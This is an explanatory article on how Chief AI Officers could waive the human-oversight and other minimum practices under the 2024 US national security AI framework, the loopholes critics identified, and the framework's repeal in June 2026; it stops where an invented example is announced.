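# Waivers and Chief AI Officer Accountability in US National Security AI Use

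## The 2024 framework and its repeal in brief

From October 2024 to June 2026, a single White House policy governed most uses of artificial intelligence in US national security systems, which are the government's intelligence, military and classified information systems. Agencies had to follow a list of safeguards before using AI for decisions with serious consequences. The human oversight safeguard required people to consider or oversee decisions based on AI, and somebody to be clearly accountable for them. But each agency's Chief AI Officer could waive that safeguard for a particular AI system for up to a year at a time, with the option of renewal. President Trump rescinded the policy on 5 June 2026.

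The Biden White House issued the policy on 24 October 2024 in two documents, a presidential memorandum (NSM-25) and the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (the 2024 framework). The framework ran to a dozen pages and contained the working rules, including the waiver rule. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ended both.

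### National security systems and the civilian rules

The AI rules a federal agency follows depend on the information system the AI is part of. Congress defined "national security system" in 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), and a system can qualify in two ways.

A system can qualify as a national security system because of what it does or because it is classified. Under the definition that NIST, the federal standards agency, reproduces, a system qualifies if its use involves intelligence activities, cryptologic work related to national security, command and control of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It also qualifies if it is "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions". According to the law firm Covington's summary, classified systems qualify if they are classified under an executive order or an act of Congress in the interest of national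 defense or foreign policy.

Congress excluded systems for routine administration, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. But that exception seems to apply only to the "direct fulfillment" category, so a payroll system that was classified at all times would probably still count.

A system can count as a national security system whichever agency owns it. Civilian agencies run such systems too, as Trump acknowledged in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a cybersecurity directive that followed the repeal within weeks and relies on the same statutory definition. One department can therefore have AI under two sets of rules. At the Department of Homeland Security, for example, a chatbot that answers routine questions from the public would come under the civilian rules, while a model built into an intelligence system would have come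 under the 2024 framework. Every federal use of AI was meant to fall under one set or the other. The framework's rules applied to the AI function itself, not to the whole information system around it, and exempted some activities, such as basic research and testing under controlled conditions.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued the first set of civilian rules, M-24-10, in March 2024 and replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025. Both exclude AI that is a component of a national security system.

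The exclusion was controversial from the start. When OMB published M-24-10 in draft, some commenters objected that the definition of a national security system was too broad. They feared that an agency could use a trivial security purpose to shield AI for law enforcement or immigration from the rules. Others asked what would happen to systems that serve both security and ordinary purposes, and some wanted no exemption for the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies at all. The budget office turned them all down in OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its published reply to the comments. It gave several reasons:

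- President Biden's executive order on AI had told it to leave national security systems out, because a separate memorandum would deal with them.
- The Advancing American AI Act, one of the statutes behind the civilian rules, places no requirements on the intelligence agencies, and its inventory requirement does not apply to the Department of Defense.
- Federal law limits the grounds on which an agency can classify a system as a national security system, so an agency can't make that designation lightly.

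Only the first of these explains the whole exclusion. The limits in the Advancing American AI Act cover the intelligence agencies and, in part, the Pentagon, but they do not apply to national security systems at the Treasury or the State Department. The exclusion of those systems rested on the President's instruction, according to OMB. Their safeguards would therefore be whatever the President put in the separate memorandum, and a later President could remove them.

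### From Executive Order 14110 to the framework

That instruction was in Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.8, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the National Security Adviser and the White House deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to draft a national security memorandum on AI. The memorandum had to cover AI used in national security systems or for military and intelligence purposes. It also had to direct specific risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, "in appropriate contexts", of foreigners.

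The 270 days ran out in late July 2024, and Biden signed the memorandum three months later. In its fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the White House called the document the first national security memorandum on AI.

In section 4.2 of NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden ordered the 2024 framework by name, required the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council to approve it, and asked for a "national security-focused counterpart" to M-24-10 that would be as consistent as feasible with the civilian rules. Most of the memorandum is about subjects other than waivers, including chips, visas for AI researchers and the testing of commercial models.

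This is why much of the 2024 framework, including the waiver, has a civilian counterpart. M-24-10 already let Chief AI Officers waive safeguards, and some commenters on its draft had told OMB that this gave one official too much discretion.

Biden also wrote the waiver into NSM-25. Agencies were to set up waiver processes that would balance the safeguards against the need to use AI for "critical agency missions and operations". The memorandum aimed for both faster adoption and responsible use, and the waiver was for cases where an agency thought it couldn't have both. Jake Sullivan, then National Security Adviser, emphasized speed when he presented the memorandum. In remarks quoted in FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. 'squandering' its lead*, he warned that the country risked losing its advantage if it didn't deploy AI "more quickly and more comprehensively". Patrick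 Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told FedScoop that national security agencies "must not be left to police themselves", and he pointed to the lack of transparency and independent oversight. He was objecting to the policy as a whole, but his objection applies especially to a rule that let an agency's own officer excuse the agency from a safeguard.

### The departments it covered

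NSM-25 named seven departments: State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. It also named the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which acted for the 18 organizations in the intelligence community. The policy also covered any other agency when it used AI as part of a national security system. It did not cover the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff.

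The heads of these departments had 180 days to issue or update guidance for their components. More officials could grant waivers than there were departments on the list, because several intelligence agencies had their own Chief AI Officers. The White House mentioned those of the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency when it set up a group to coordinate AI policy.

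### The four pillars

The 2024 framework had four parts, which its drafters called pillars.

1. Use restrictions: agencies could not use AI for certain purposes at all, and they had to identify other uses as high-impact.
2. Minimum practices: agencies had to follow a set of safeguards before using high-impact AI, unless the Chief AI Officer waived one or more of them.
3. Cataloguing and monitoring: agencies had to make a yearly inventory of their high-impact AI, appoint a Chief AI Officer and an AI governance board, and assign officials to oversee their use of AI.
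4. Training and accountability: agencies had to train their staff and adopt policies that made clear who assessed the risks of AI and how people would answer for their use of it.

The 2024 framework defined high-impact AI as AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks, such as those to national security, safety or civil rights. For example, AI used to decide whether someone is a suspected terrorist would qualify if the decision could affect that person's liberty or job.

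Such AI required twelve safeguards, called the minimum practices. These included assessing the AI's risks and benefits, testing it under realistic conditions, training its operators, monitoring it once it was in use, and meeting the human-oversight duty. AI that affected an agency's own personnel, for example in hiring or promotion, required four further steps, including notice and a chance to appeal.

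A waiver was a written decision that an agency need not follow one or more minimum practices for a specific AI application or component. The power to grant waivers belonged to the Chief AI Officer, the senior official who coordinated the agency's use of AI and managed its risks, and could not be delegated. To grant one, the officer had to find that following the practices would increase certain risks, impede critical operations, or gravely damage national security.

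The Chief AI Officer could waive human oversight requirements for high-impact AI in general, but could not waive the prohibitions in the 2024 framework's first pillar. One of these barred removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons, and the framework did not authorize any official to waive it.

The public would have seen little of how this worked. Civilian agencies had to publish inventories of their AI, but FedScoop noted that there was no such requirement for the national security inventories, which went to the National Security Adviser.

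### Weapons

The 2024 framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to a separate Pentagon policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, summarizes the directive as requiring that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a letter of 12 June 2026 to Pete Hegseth, the department's head, Senator Gallego (2026) described the directive as the core Pentagon policy since January 2023.

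Under the 2024 framework, a Chief AI Officer could waive human oversight for uses such as identifying people by their biometrics, assessing security threats, deciding immigration cases and producing intelligence analysis. A waiver did not authorize a weapon to fire on its own, which is the subject of much of the public argument about human control of military AI. Some of the uses a waiver could cover can still lead to the use of force, since the framework's high-impact category included tracking individuals in real time for military action.

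### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2024 | Biden signs NSM-25, and the White House issues the 2024 framework |
| 23 December 2024 | Deadline for covered agencies to appoint a Chief AI Officer (60 days) |
| 22 April 2025 | Deadline for covered agencies to begin following the minimum practices (180 days) |
| 5 June 2026 | Trump signs NSPM-11, which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" |

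The first deadline fell under Biden and the second under Trump. Before the second deadline, on 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code. NSM-25 was a separate directive and was not revoked with the order. After the November 2024 election, lawyers at Covington wrote that it remained to be seen whether Trump would rescind, replace or keep the memorandum. The best evidence that it stayed in force is that he rescinded it in June 2026.

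On 3 April 2025, less than three weeks before the 2024 framework's minimum practices were due to start, OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the new civilian rules, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The rules state that national security systems "are governed through other policy". As examples of that policy, a footnote lists the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence community's ethics principles and Directive 3000.09, but neither NSM-25 nor the 2024 framework. The omission had no legal effect because these were only examples, but an official who relied on the footnote would have missed the one policy with a deadline that month.

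The minimum practices were mandatory for a little over 13 months. A full-year waiver granted the day they took effect would have come up for renewal only once before the repeal, so there was little time for a track record to develop.

Trump did not name the 2024 framework in NSPM-11, but NSM-25 had ordered it by title, so "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it. The White House's general explanation was that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption. Trump also ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems, due within 90 days.

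## What the human-oversight duty required

The human-oversight duty applied to high-impact AI and to AI that affected an agency's own personnel. An agency therefore had to classify each use of AI to know whether the duty applied.

### Which uses triggered the duty

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* required agencies to review every existing or planned use of AI. A use could qualify as high-impact by meeting a general definition or by involving a listed activity.

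The general definition applied when the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to security, safety, civil rights, privacy, democratic values or international norms. Because the wording was "a" rather than "the" principal basis, the decision could also rest on other things.

A use could meet this definition even when a person made the final decision. If an analyst relies mainly on a model's score, the score is a principal basis for the analyst's decision. In M-25-21, OMB told civilian agencies that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight of the decision. The 2024 framework did not state this explicitly, but its definition suggests the same.

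The list worked differently. Agencies had to presume that AI was high-impact if it "controls or significantly influences the outcomes" of any of these activities:

- tracking or identifying people in real time, based solely on biometrics such as faces or fingerprints, for military or law enforcement action
- classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist, an insider threat or another national security threat, to inform decisions that could affect the person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status or constitutional rights
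- determining someone's immigration classification or entry into the United States
- designing, testing or managing sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone could unintentionally turn into weapons
- deploying malicious software that lets AI, without human oversight, rewrite code in risky ways, spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure
- using AI as the sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis
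- any activity on OMB's civilian list, if it took place in the United States, affected US persons or had a bearing on immigration.

The last item added many uses by bringing in the civilian list, an appendix to M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That list includes social media monitoring by law enforcement, license plate readers, facial recognition in public places and the control of dams and power grids.

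"Significantly influences" is an easier test to meet than "a principal basis". Suppose a model ranks travelers by how likely they are to be terrorists, and an analyst checks each ranking against other intelligence before putting anyone on a watchlist. The ranking might not be a principal basis for the decision, but it would almost certainly influence the outcome. The agency would have to start by presuming that the model was high-impact.

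The separate test for AI that affected personnel was whether its output was "a significant basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly serious effect on a service member, a civilian employee or someone with a job offer. "A significant basis" is a lower bar than "a principal basis".

Each agency was responsible for applying these tests, and the 2024 framework did not say which official should do it. Department heads could add categories to the high-impact list, and they had to publish an unclassified version of their additions and send the list to the National Security Adviser. But nobody outside the agency had to review its decision on a particular use. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, recommended that high-impact operations generally go through a process led by the Council. In her comments, published by the online law and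 national security forum Just Security, she compared this to the reviews that reportedly exist for targeted killings and offensive cyber operations.

### The wording of the duty

A single sentence required agencies to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight of AI-based decisions or actions". They had to do this partly by making specific people clearly accountable for those decisions and actions, and by maintaining "appropriate processes for escalation and senior-leadership approval".

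The 2024 framework defined neither "consideration" nor "oversight". Consideration most naturally means that a person thinks about an AI output before the agency acts on it, and oversight that a person supervises the system without necessarily looking at every output. The "and/or" between the two terms suggests that either could be enough.

The duty probably did not require a person to approve each output. The sentence contains no such requirement, and the high-impact list is evidence against reading one into it. That list includes malicious software designed to let AI work "automatically and without human oversight". Because the drafters classed this software as high-impact rather than prohibiting it, an agency could use it if it followed the minimum practices, including the human-oversight duty. Unless the drafters expected a waiver every time, they must have thought that people could oversee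 such an operation without approving each of the software's actions, for instance by authorizing the operation and watching its results.

To comply, an agency that used a model to flag employees as possible insider threats would have needed at least three things: people who considered the flags or supervised the model, someone answerable for what the agency did about the flags, and a way for staff to take difficult cases to senior leaders. An investigator could have read every flag before anyone acted on it, or a supervisor could have checked a sample once a month, if the agency judged that appropriate. The sentence did not specify how much time the reviewer needed, or whether the reviewer had to see the underlying evidence or be able to switch the model off.

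The civilian version, OMB's M-24-10, was firmer. It required agencies to identify the decisions in which AI was "not permitted to act without additional human oversight, intervention, and accountability". If a person could not step in immediately, the agency had to ensure that the AI had a fail-safe to minimize the risk of significant harm. The 2024 framework left out the word "intervention" and the fail-safe, but added processes for escalation and senior approval.

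The 2024 framework also gave members of the public less protection than M-24-10. Under M-24-10, people who received a negative decision from rights-impacting AI were supposed to have access to human consideration and a possible remedy, where practicable. The framework offered this only to people affected by personnel decisions, such as an employee denied a promotion, so it gave no such safeguard to a traveler on a watchlist.

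The intelligence agencies, however, were exempt from the civilian minimum practices, which OMB only encouraged them to follow. For the CIA or the National Security Agency, even the vaguer duty was a new obligation.

The accountability part of the duty probably changed little in the armed forces. A government official told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the framework solidified an existing US policy. According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, that policy holds commanders accountable for what their organizations do, whether or not AI plays an important role. This kind of accountability establishes who is responsible for a mistake but doesn't require anyone to look for it beforehand, which is the purpose of consideration and oversight.

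### The other minimum practices

The table gives all twelve minimum practices, along with the wording that left agencies room for judgment.

| Practice | What the agency had to do | Room for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and impact assessment | Assess the AI's purpose, benefits, risks and data, and not use it unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the unmitigated risks | Data checks "to the extent practicable" |
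| Realistic testing | Confirm that the AI would work as intended, or not use it | Test "sufficiently" |
| Independent evaluation | Have a reviewer from outside the development work evaluate the system | "To the extent practicable" |
| Bias | Identify and mitigate factors that could cause unlawful discrimination or harmful bias | Comparison of demographic groups "if applicable" |
| Overreliance | Develop processes, including training, to stop people from relying on the AI too much | No standard for success |
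| Operator training | Train and assess operators on the particular use, its limits and how it could fail | "Appropriate" training |
| Human oversight | Ensure human consideration or oversight, accountability and escalation | "Appropriate", twice |
| Reporting channels | Let staff report unsafe or prohibited uses, and protect those who do | "Appropriate" processes |
| Monitoring | Regularly test and monitor the AI and share the results with its operators | No fixed interval |
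| Periodic human review | Check whether the context, risks, benefits or needs had changed | "At appropriate intervals" |
| Emerging risks | Mitigate new risks that monitoring or reviews turned up | "As appropriate" |
| Escalation of risky uses | Have processes for senior leaders to approve uses with significant risks, including risks to US reputation or foreign policy | "Appropriate" processes |

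Several of these practices exist because a person in charge of an AI system may still miss its errors. One reason is automation bias, which OMB defines as the tendency to favor the suggestions of automated systems too much and to ignore or not look for contradictory information. In NSM-25, the White House (2024) listed overreliance among the risks of AI and warned that operators who don't understand a system's limits may be less able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

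The practice on overreliance addressed automation bias. Training taught operators where the AI was likely to fail, and monitoring was supposed to show them how well it was currently working. A reviewer of terrorism flags who knows that the model does badly on common names, for example, can check flags on those names more closely. Without that knowledge, the reviewer may have little reason to disagree with the model.

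In the periodic human reviews, people assessed whether the system as a whole still suited the job, rather than judging its individual outputs. Under M-24-10, OMB required civilian agencies to conduct these reviews at least once a year and after any significant modification. The 2024 framework set no minimum frequency.

A Chief AI Officer could waive the practices one at a time, so an agency could have kept the human-oversight duty while waiving operator training and the measures against overreliance. The human reviewer would then have been less able to notice when the AI was wrong. Counting only waivers of the human-oversight duty would therefore have understated how far waivers could weaken oversight.

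### What no waiver could cover

The waiver clause did not cover the prohibited uses, as Liang also noted in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024). The White House rarely banned a use outright and more often allowed it with conditions, according to Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* (2024).

The 2024 framework had nine specific prohibitions, on top of a general ban on using AI illegally or in ways that posed unacceptable risks. Five were mainly about individual rights. Agencies could not use AI to:

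- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional and other legal rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion
- detect people's emotions, unless there was a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of consenting government staff
- infer characteristics such as religion, sexual orientation or political identity solely from biometric data.

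The other four limited how far AI could replace human judgment, or required a warning when it did.

A human had to stay "in the loop" for the critical steps in "informing and executing" a President's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Because the requirement covered "informing", it applied to critical steps in advising the President on the decision as well as carrying it out. AI could contribute to those steps as long as a human remained in the loop.

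**Casualty estimates.** Before a strike, agencies could not use AI to estimate collateral damage and casualties, or to identify whether noncombatants were present, unless they tested the AI rigorously throughout its lifecycle and the trained personnel responsible for the estimates oversaw it, "exercising appropriate levels of judgment and care". This was stricter than the general duty because it specified who had to oversee the AI. A Chief AI Officer could not waive these conditions, since they were part of a prohibition.

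AI could not make the final determination of a person's immigration classification or entry into the country, but it could influence that determination, since the high-impact list included that use. A waiver could have removed the general duty to oversee the AI's contribution, but it could not have let the AI make the final decision.

Agencies could disseminate an intelligence report based solely on AI outputs only if it carried "sufficient warnings" to the reader. Producing finished analysis by AI alone was also a high-impact use, so the human-oversight duty applied to it. If a Chief AI Officer had waived that duty, the agency could have disseminated an analysis that no human had considered, provided that it carried the warning, which was mandatory in all cases.

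The Chief AI Officer had no control over these prohibitions, but the National Security Council's Deputies Committee could change them by amending the 2024 framework, which did not require a new presidential memorandum. CSIS gave this easier amendment process as one reason for having two separate documents.

The waiver clause applied only to minimum practices, so it also did not cover the accountability policies that the framework's fourth pillar required. The framework advised against deploying any AI system without adequate policies and procedures, "such as approvals by appropriate officials". A waiver of the human-oversight duty would have left both provisions in place, so an agency that stopped overseeing an AI system's decisions would still have needed a policy on who was accountable for them.

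It is less clear whether the waiver clause covered the extra safeguards for personnel, such as the human appeal. The framework called them "additional procedural safeguards" but also "practices", and listed them under the heading for minimum practices. Liang described waivers as available for both high-impact uses and uses affecting personnel.

### Weaker oversight without a waiver

An agency that wanted to avoid the duty could find that its AI was not high-impact, which was simpler than using a waiver. A waiver required a written determination and a report to the National Security Adviser. The 2024 framework required neither for that finding, even if the use was on the list. A use found not to be high-impact would also have been missing from the yearly inventory of high-impact AI.

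The agency had to presume that the watchlist model was high-impact, but evidence can normally rebut a presumption. The agency could argue that the analyst's own judgment was the real basis for each decision, and conclude that the AI was not high-impact and the human-oversight duty did not apply. It would then no longer have to involve an analyst, even though it had relied on the analyst's involvement to reach that conclusion.

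Civilian agencies have the same option, with more documentation and reporting requirements. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could find that a listed use did not meet the definition. The officer needed a documented risk assessment of the particular system and had to report the finding to OMB within 30 days. The agency also had to publish a summary where the law allowed. M-25-21 lets another official make the finding, but that official must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing.

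Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told Federal News Network that agencies could exempt themselves even from M-24-10, the stricter version, in two main ways, by waiver or by deciding that an AI system was not a principal basis for a decision. He called the criteria "highly subjective". His criticism applies more strongly to the 2024 framework, which also used the phrase "principal basis" but did not require an agency to explain its determination.

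Some checks existed, but they depended on the agency itself. Chief AI Officers had to oversee compliance and stay aware of their agencies' AI activities, so they could have challenged a doubtful finding. A department could also have required written findings in its own guidance.

The words "solely" and "sole" gave agencies another way to avoid the restrictions. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center told Just Security that most of the prohibitions were "very narrowly scoped", and gave the ban on targeting people solely for exercising their rights as an example. Agencies can usually point to some additional reason, she said. The high-impact list had the same problem. An agency that tracked someone by face and by phone location was no longer relying solely on biometrics, and if an analyst rewrote two paragraphs of an AI-generated report, AI was arguably no longer the sole means of producing it.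 Such uses could still be high-impact under the general definition or OMB's civilian list, but the agency could more easily have argued that they weren't.

Finally, an agency could accept that the duty applied but interpret it loosely. The American Civil Liberties Union, in a statement quoted by Liang, criticized the policy for "allowing agencies to decide for themselves how to mitigate the risks". The wording of the human-oversight duty supports this criticism, because it required "appropriate" oversight and let each agency judge what was appropriate.

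There is a reasonable case for flexible wording, because the same sentence had to cover hiring software, border screening and cyber operations. Requiring human approval of every action would sometimes defeat the purpose of using AI. OMB gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum struck a good balance between making clear what was prohibited and enabling rapid adoption.

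The drafters could have let agencies choose their form of oversight and still required them to write down what they chose and why, or to give reviewers the power to stop a system. Under the vague wording they adopted, an agency could have assigned one official to skim thousands of AI-generated flags a week and called that appropriate oversight. It would not have needed a waiver, so nobody would have had to sign a statement that the agency was not meeting the duty.

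## How a Chief AI Officer could waive a safeguard

An agency that wanted to stop following a minimum practice needed a waiver. Under the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, the Chief AI Officer could waive the practice for up to a year after consulting colleagues, obtaining or carrying out a risk assessment, and determining in writing that following the practice would cause certain kinds of harm.

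### Consultation

The Chief AI Officer had to consult the agency's "civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant agency officials". Because of the "or", a Chief AI Officer could apparently have skipped the privacy office and consulted only the managers who wanted the waiver. A more protective reading is that other officials were a fallback for agencies without a privacy and civil liberties officer, since the law requires one only in certain agencies, but the text doesn't include that limit, which would have been easy to write.

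The Chief AI Officer also didn't need the consent of the officials consulted, and could grant a waiver over an objection without recording or answering it. The privacy and civil liberties officers had to include every waiver in their annual reporting, so they would have learned of each one eventually, but by then it might have been in force for months.

Twelve advocacy groups had asked for more than this in a letter to the White House that the Brennan Center (2024) published three months before the framework came out. They wanted the framework to explain the role of the privacy and civil rights offices in decisions about AI. They also wanted those offices strengthened because, in their view, the offices had often been unable to protect constitutional norms when these conflicted with operational needs.

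### The written determination and the risk assessment

The officer could waive a practice only "after making a written determination". The framework had no procedure for oral or emergency waivers, and an officer could not use a waiver to excuse an earlier violation. The framework set no minimum length or format for the determination, so a one-page memo might have been enough. The memo still needed some substance, because the officer had to report the justification and supporting evidence to the National Security Adviser.

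The officer had to base the determination on a "system-specific" and "context-specific" risk assessment, which meant assessing the particular tool in the setting where the agency used it. A general claim that human review slows down AI would not have been enough. For example, a face-matching system might work well on passport photos and badly on drone footage, so an assessment of the passport use would not have supported a waiver for the drone use.

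The assessment used to justify a waiver was separate from the risk and impact assessment, which was one of the minimum practices. An officer could waive the risk and impact assessment too, but would still have needed some assessment to justify doing so.

The framework did not specify who should assess the risk for a waiver, and it did not require anyone to check the assessment. The Chief AI Officer's duties included conducting risk assessments, so the same person could assess the risk and then decide on the waiver.

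### The grounds

The officer had to find that following the practice would do at least one of these things:

- increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety
- create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations
- create exceptionally grave damage to national security.

The framework defined none of these phrases, so their application depended on the officer's judgment, although the wording about grave damage closely resembles language in the rules on classified information.

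**Increased risks.** A safeguard can itself make people less safe or invade their privacy. To test whether a model is less accurate for some ethnic groups, an agency may have to collect data on people's ethnicity. An analyst who checks a model's output may have to read private messages that only a machine would otherwise have processed. A defensive system that waits for human approval may act too late.

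The problem with this ground is that it did not clearly require the officer to weigh one risk against another. The civilian test, as the General Services Administration's *AI compliance plan* (2025) describes it, is whether meeting the requirement would increase "overall risks to safety or rights", but the 2024 framework left out the word "overall".

Suppose analysts review terrorism flags. Their reviews slightly increase the privacy risk to the people whose files they read, but greatly reduce the risk that the agency detains the wrong person. The framework's wording arguably allowed the officer to grant a waiver because of the small increase in privacy risk, but the civilian test did not.

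The broadest ground for a waiver was an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The framework did not specify which operations were critical, what counted as an impediment, or who had to find it unacceptable. An intelligence agency could plausibly describe most of its operations as critical. The framework also didn't exclude impediments that the agency itself had caused. An agency that assigned two analysts to review thousands of flags a week could have argued that human review was holding up its work, even though the delay came from having too few analysts.

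The Brennan Center objected to the same phrase in the civilian rules, calling the standard a significant loophole that was "likely to be too easily met in practice". That seems right, though the words "unacceptable" and "critical" impose some limit. A tolerable delay wouldn't qualify, and an officer would have had trouble arguing that a tool for sorting job applications was critical to operations. "Unacceptable" also implies weighing the delay against the harm the safeguard prevents, but the officer had no criteria for doing so.

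The waiver clause applied the wording of the Top Secret standard, "exceptionally grave damage", to the harm from following a safeguard. Officials classify information as Top Secret if they could reasonably expect its unauthorized disclosure to cause that level of damage to national security. For Secret information, the standard is "serious damage".

An official who classifies something as Top Secret must also be able to identify or describe the damage. The waiver clause did not repeat that condition, though the written determination served a similar purpose. But the officer had to find that following the practice *would* do the damage, which is more demanding than a reasonable expectation that it could.

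Few practices would meet this test. One possible case is an independent evaluation that required showing an extremely sensitive program to outsiders. But an officer would rarely have needed this ground, because if following a practice would gravely damage national security, it would almost always be an unacceptable impediment to some critical operation as well. The main exception would be damage to another agency, such as the exposure of its source.

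Ashley Deeks, a former National Security Council lawyer, recommended "a high bar" for waivers in Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, although she was discussing waivers from an interagency review that the framework did not create. The grave-damage test was a high bar, but an officer needed only one ground to grant a waiver. The difficulty of getting one therefore depended on the easiest ground, which was the operations test.

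Other experts reached similar conclusions about the policy as a whole. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, told Just Security that the executive branch was "not tying its hands", since it could set the safeguards aside in favor of national security demands. Toh (2025) wrote in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, an article about that year's defense legislation, that NSM-25 gave agencies "sweeping discretion" to waive its safeguards. He added that Congress had neither closed nor endorsed these loopholes.

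### Scope

A waiver could cover "one or more" of the minimum practices, but only for "a specific AI application or component", so an officer could not excuse a whole agency or every tool of a certain type. But the officer could waive all twelve practices for a single tool.

Each practice probably needed its own justification, because the officer had to find that fulfilling "the minimum practice", in the singular, would cause the harm. If human review was too slow, that was a reason to waive the review but not to stop training the operators.

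The word "component" is harder to interpret. Agencies often build several tools on one model, and a waiver for the model could in theory have covered every tool that used it. The requirement for a context-specific assessment is a strong argument against this reading. An officer who had assessed the model only for translating documents could not reasonably have applied the waiver to a watchlist.

The framework did not mention partial waivers. But an officer who could waive the entire human-oversight duty could presumably have waived only part of it, for example by ending the review of individual outputs while keeping a named official accountable for them.

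### Duration, renewal and revocation

A waiver could last up to a year, or less if the officer chose. When it expired, the safeguard applied again unless the officer renewed the waiver. This was one of the better features of the clause, because the safeguard would return even if everyone forgot about the waiver.

The civilian rules were weaker on this point. Some commenters on the draft had asked for time limits. OMB responded by requiring Chief AI Officers to certify each year that their waivers were still valid and to publish a summary of each one.

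The framework also required the Chief AI Officer to review all the agency's waivers each year and decide whether to reauthorize each one. It didn't explain what reauthorization required. The more sensible reading is that the officer had to make a new determination, because the grounds for a waiver should still be true when it is renewed. But an officer in a hurry might have signed the previous year's memo again without making one.

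The framework also left unclear whether officers had to report renewals to the National Security Adviser. It required a report within three days of "granting or revoking" a waiver but did not mention renewing one. If an officer did not treat a renewal as a new grant, a waiver could have continued for years after a single report.

The Chief AI Officer could revoke a waiver at any time before it expired. The officer had to report the revocation and the reasons for it, but did not have to meet any test to revoke the waiver.

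The officer also had to reassess a waiver after "a significant change to the conditions or context in which the AI is used". This would have covered moving a tool from one group of people to another, or from peacetime to a war. It less clearly covered a change to the AI itself. If a vendor replaced the model inside a tool and the agency kept using the tool in the same way, an officer could have argued that the context was unchanged, even though the new model might make different mistakes.

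The framework set no deadline for a reassessment and did not suspend the waiver in the meantime. If the officer had also waived monitoring and periodic human reviews, the agency would have been less likely to notice any changes.

### What the clause left out

A waiver needed approval only from the Chief AI Officer, not from the department head, the agency's lawyers or its AI governance board. The General Services Administration, the civilian agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing, chose a stricter process for its own AI. Each request there must include a risk assessment and be approved by both the AI governance board and the Chief AI Officer. A national security agency could have done the same, since NSM-25 left agencies to develop their own waiver processes. Requiring a single signature is faster and makes clear who made the decision, but one person's mistake is then enough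 to waive a safeguard that should have stayed in place.

The framework did not require the officer to replace a waived safeguard with another. An officer who ended human review of every output could have required a weekly check of a sample instead, but did not have to. Nor did the officer have to consider whether a smaller change would solve the problem. The advocacy groups had asked in their letter that any waiver be "strictly necessary and time limited". The framework set a time limit but did not require strict necessity.

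By contrast, Trump attached conditions to a different kind of exception in NSPM-11. The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against White House AI policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year. Each exception requires "appropriate risk mitigation measures and enhanced oversight", and the head of the agency must report it personally. An agency that keeps such a company under contract therefore has to do more to limit the risk than an agency that waived human oversight did.

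The 2024 framework had one indirect protection. An AI system's benefits were supposed to outweigh its unmitigated risks, and waiving human oversight would normally increase those risks, so a careful agency would have repeated its risk and impact assessment. But the Chief AI Officer could waive the assessment requirement too.

The officer could renew a waiver any number of times, as long as they kept finding that a ground applied. An agency could therefore have used a tool for ten years under one-year waivers, and at some point the exception would have become its normal policy.

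The agency did not have to tell the people affected that it had waived a safeguard. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU told Just Security that the policy's lack of provisions on notice and redress was "a huge hole" that would leave people harmed by AI with little recourse. But a waiver could not remove rights that came from other laws. Some commenters on the civilian rules had feared that an agency could waive the notice that due process requires. OMB answered that its practices add to existing legal requirements rather than replace them. The same must be true of the 2024 framework, since a White House policy can't override the Constitution or a statute.

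### An invented example

The agency, the tool and the figures in this example are invented. The dates and rules are those of the framework and its repeal.

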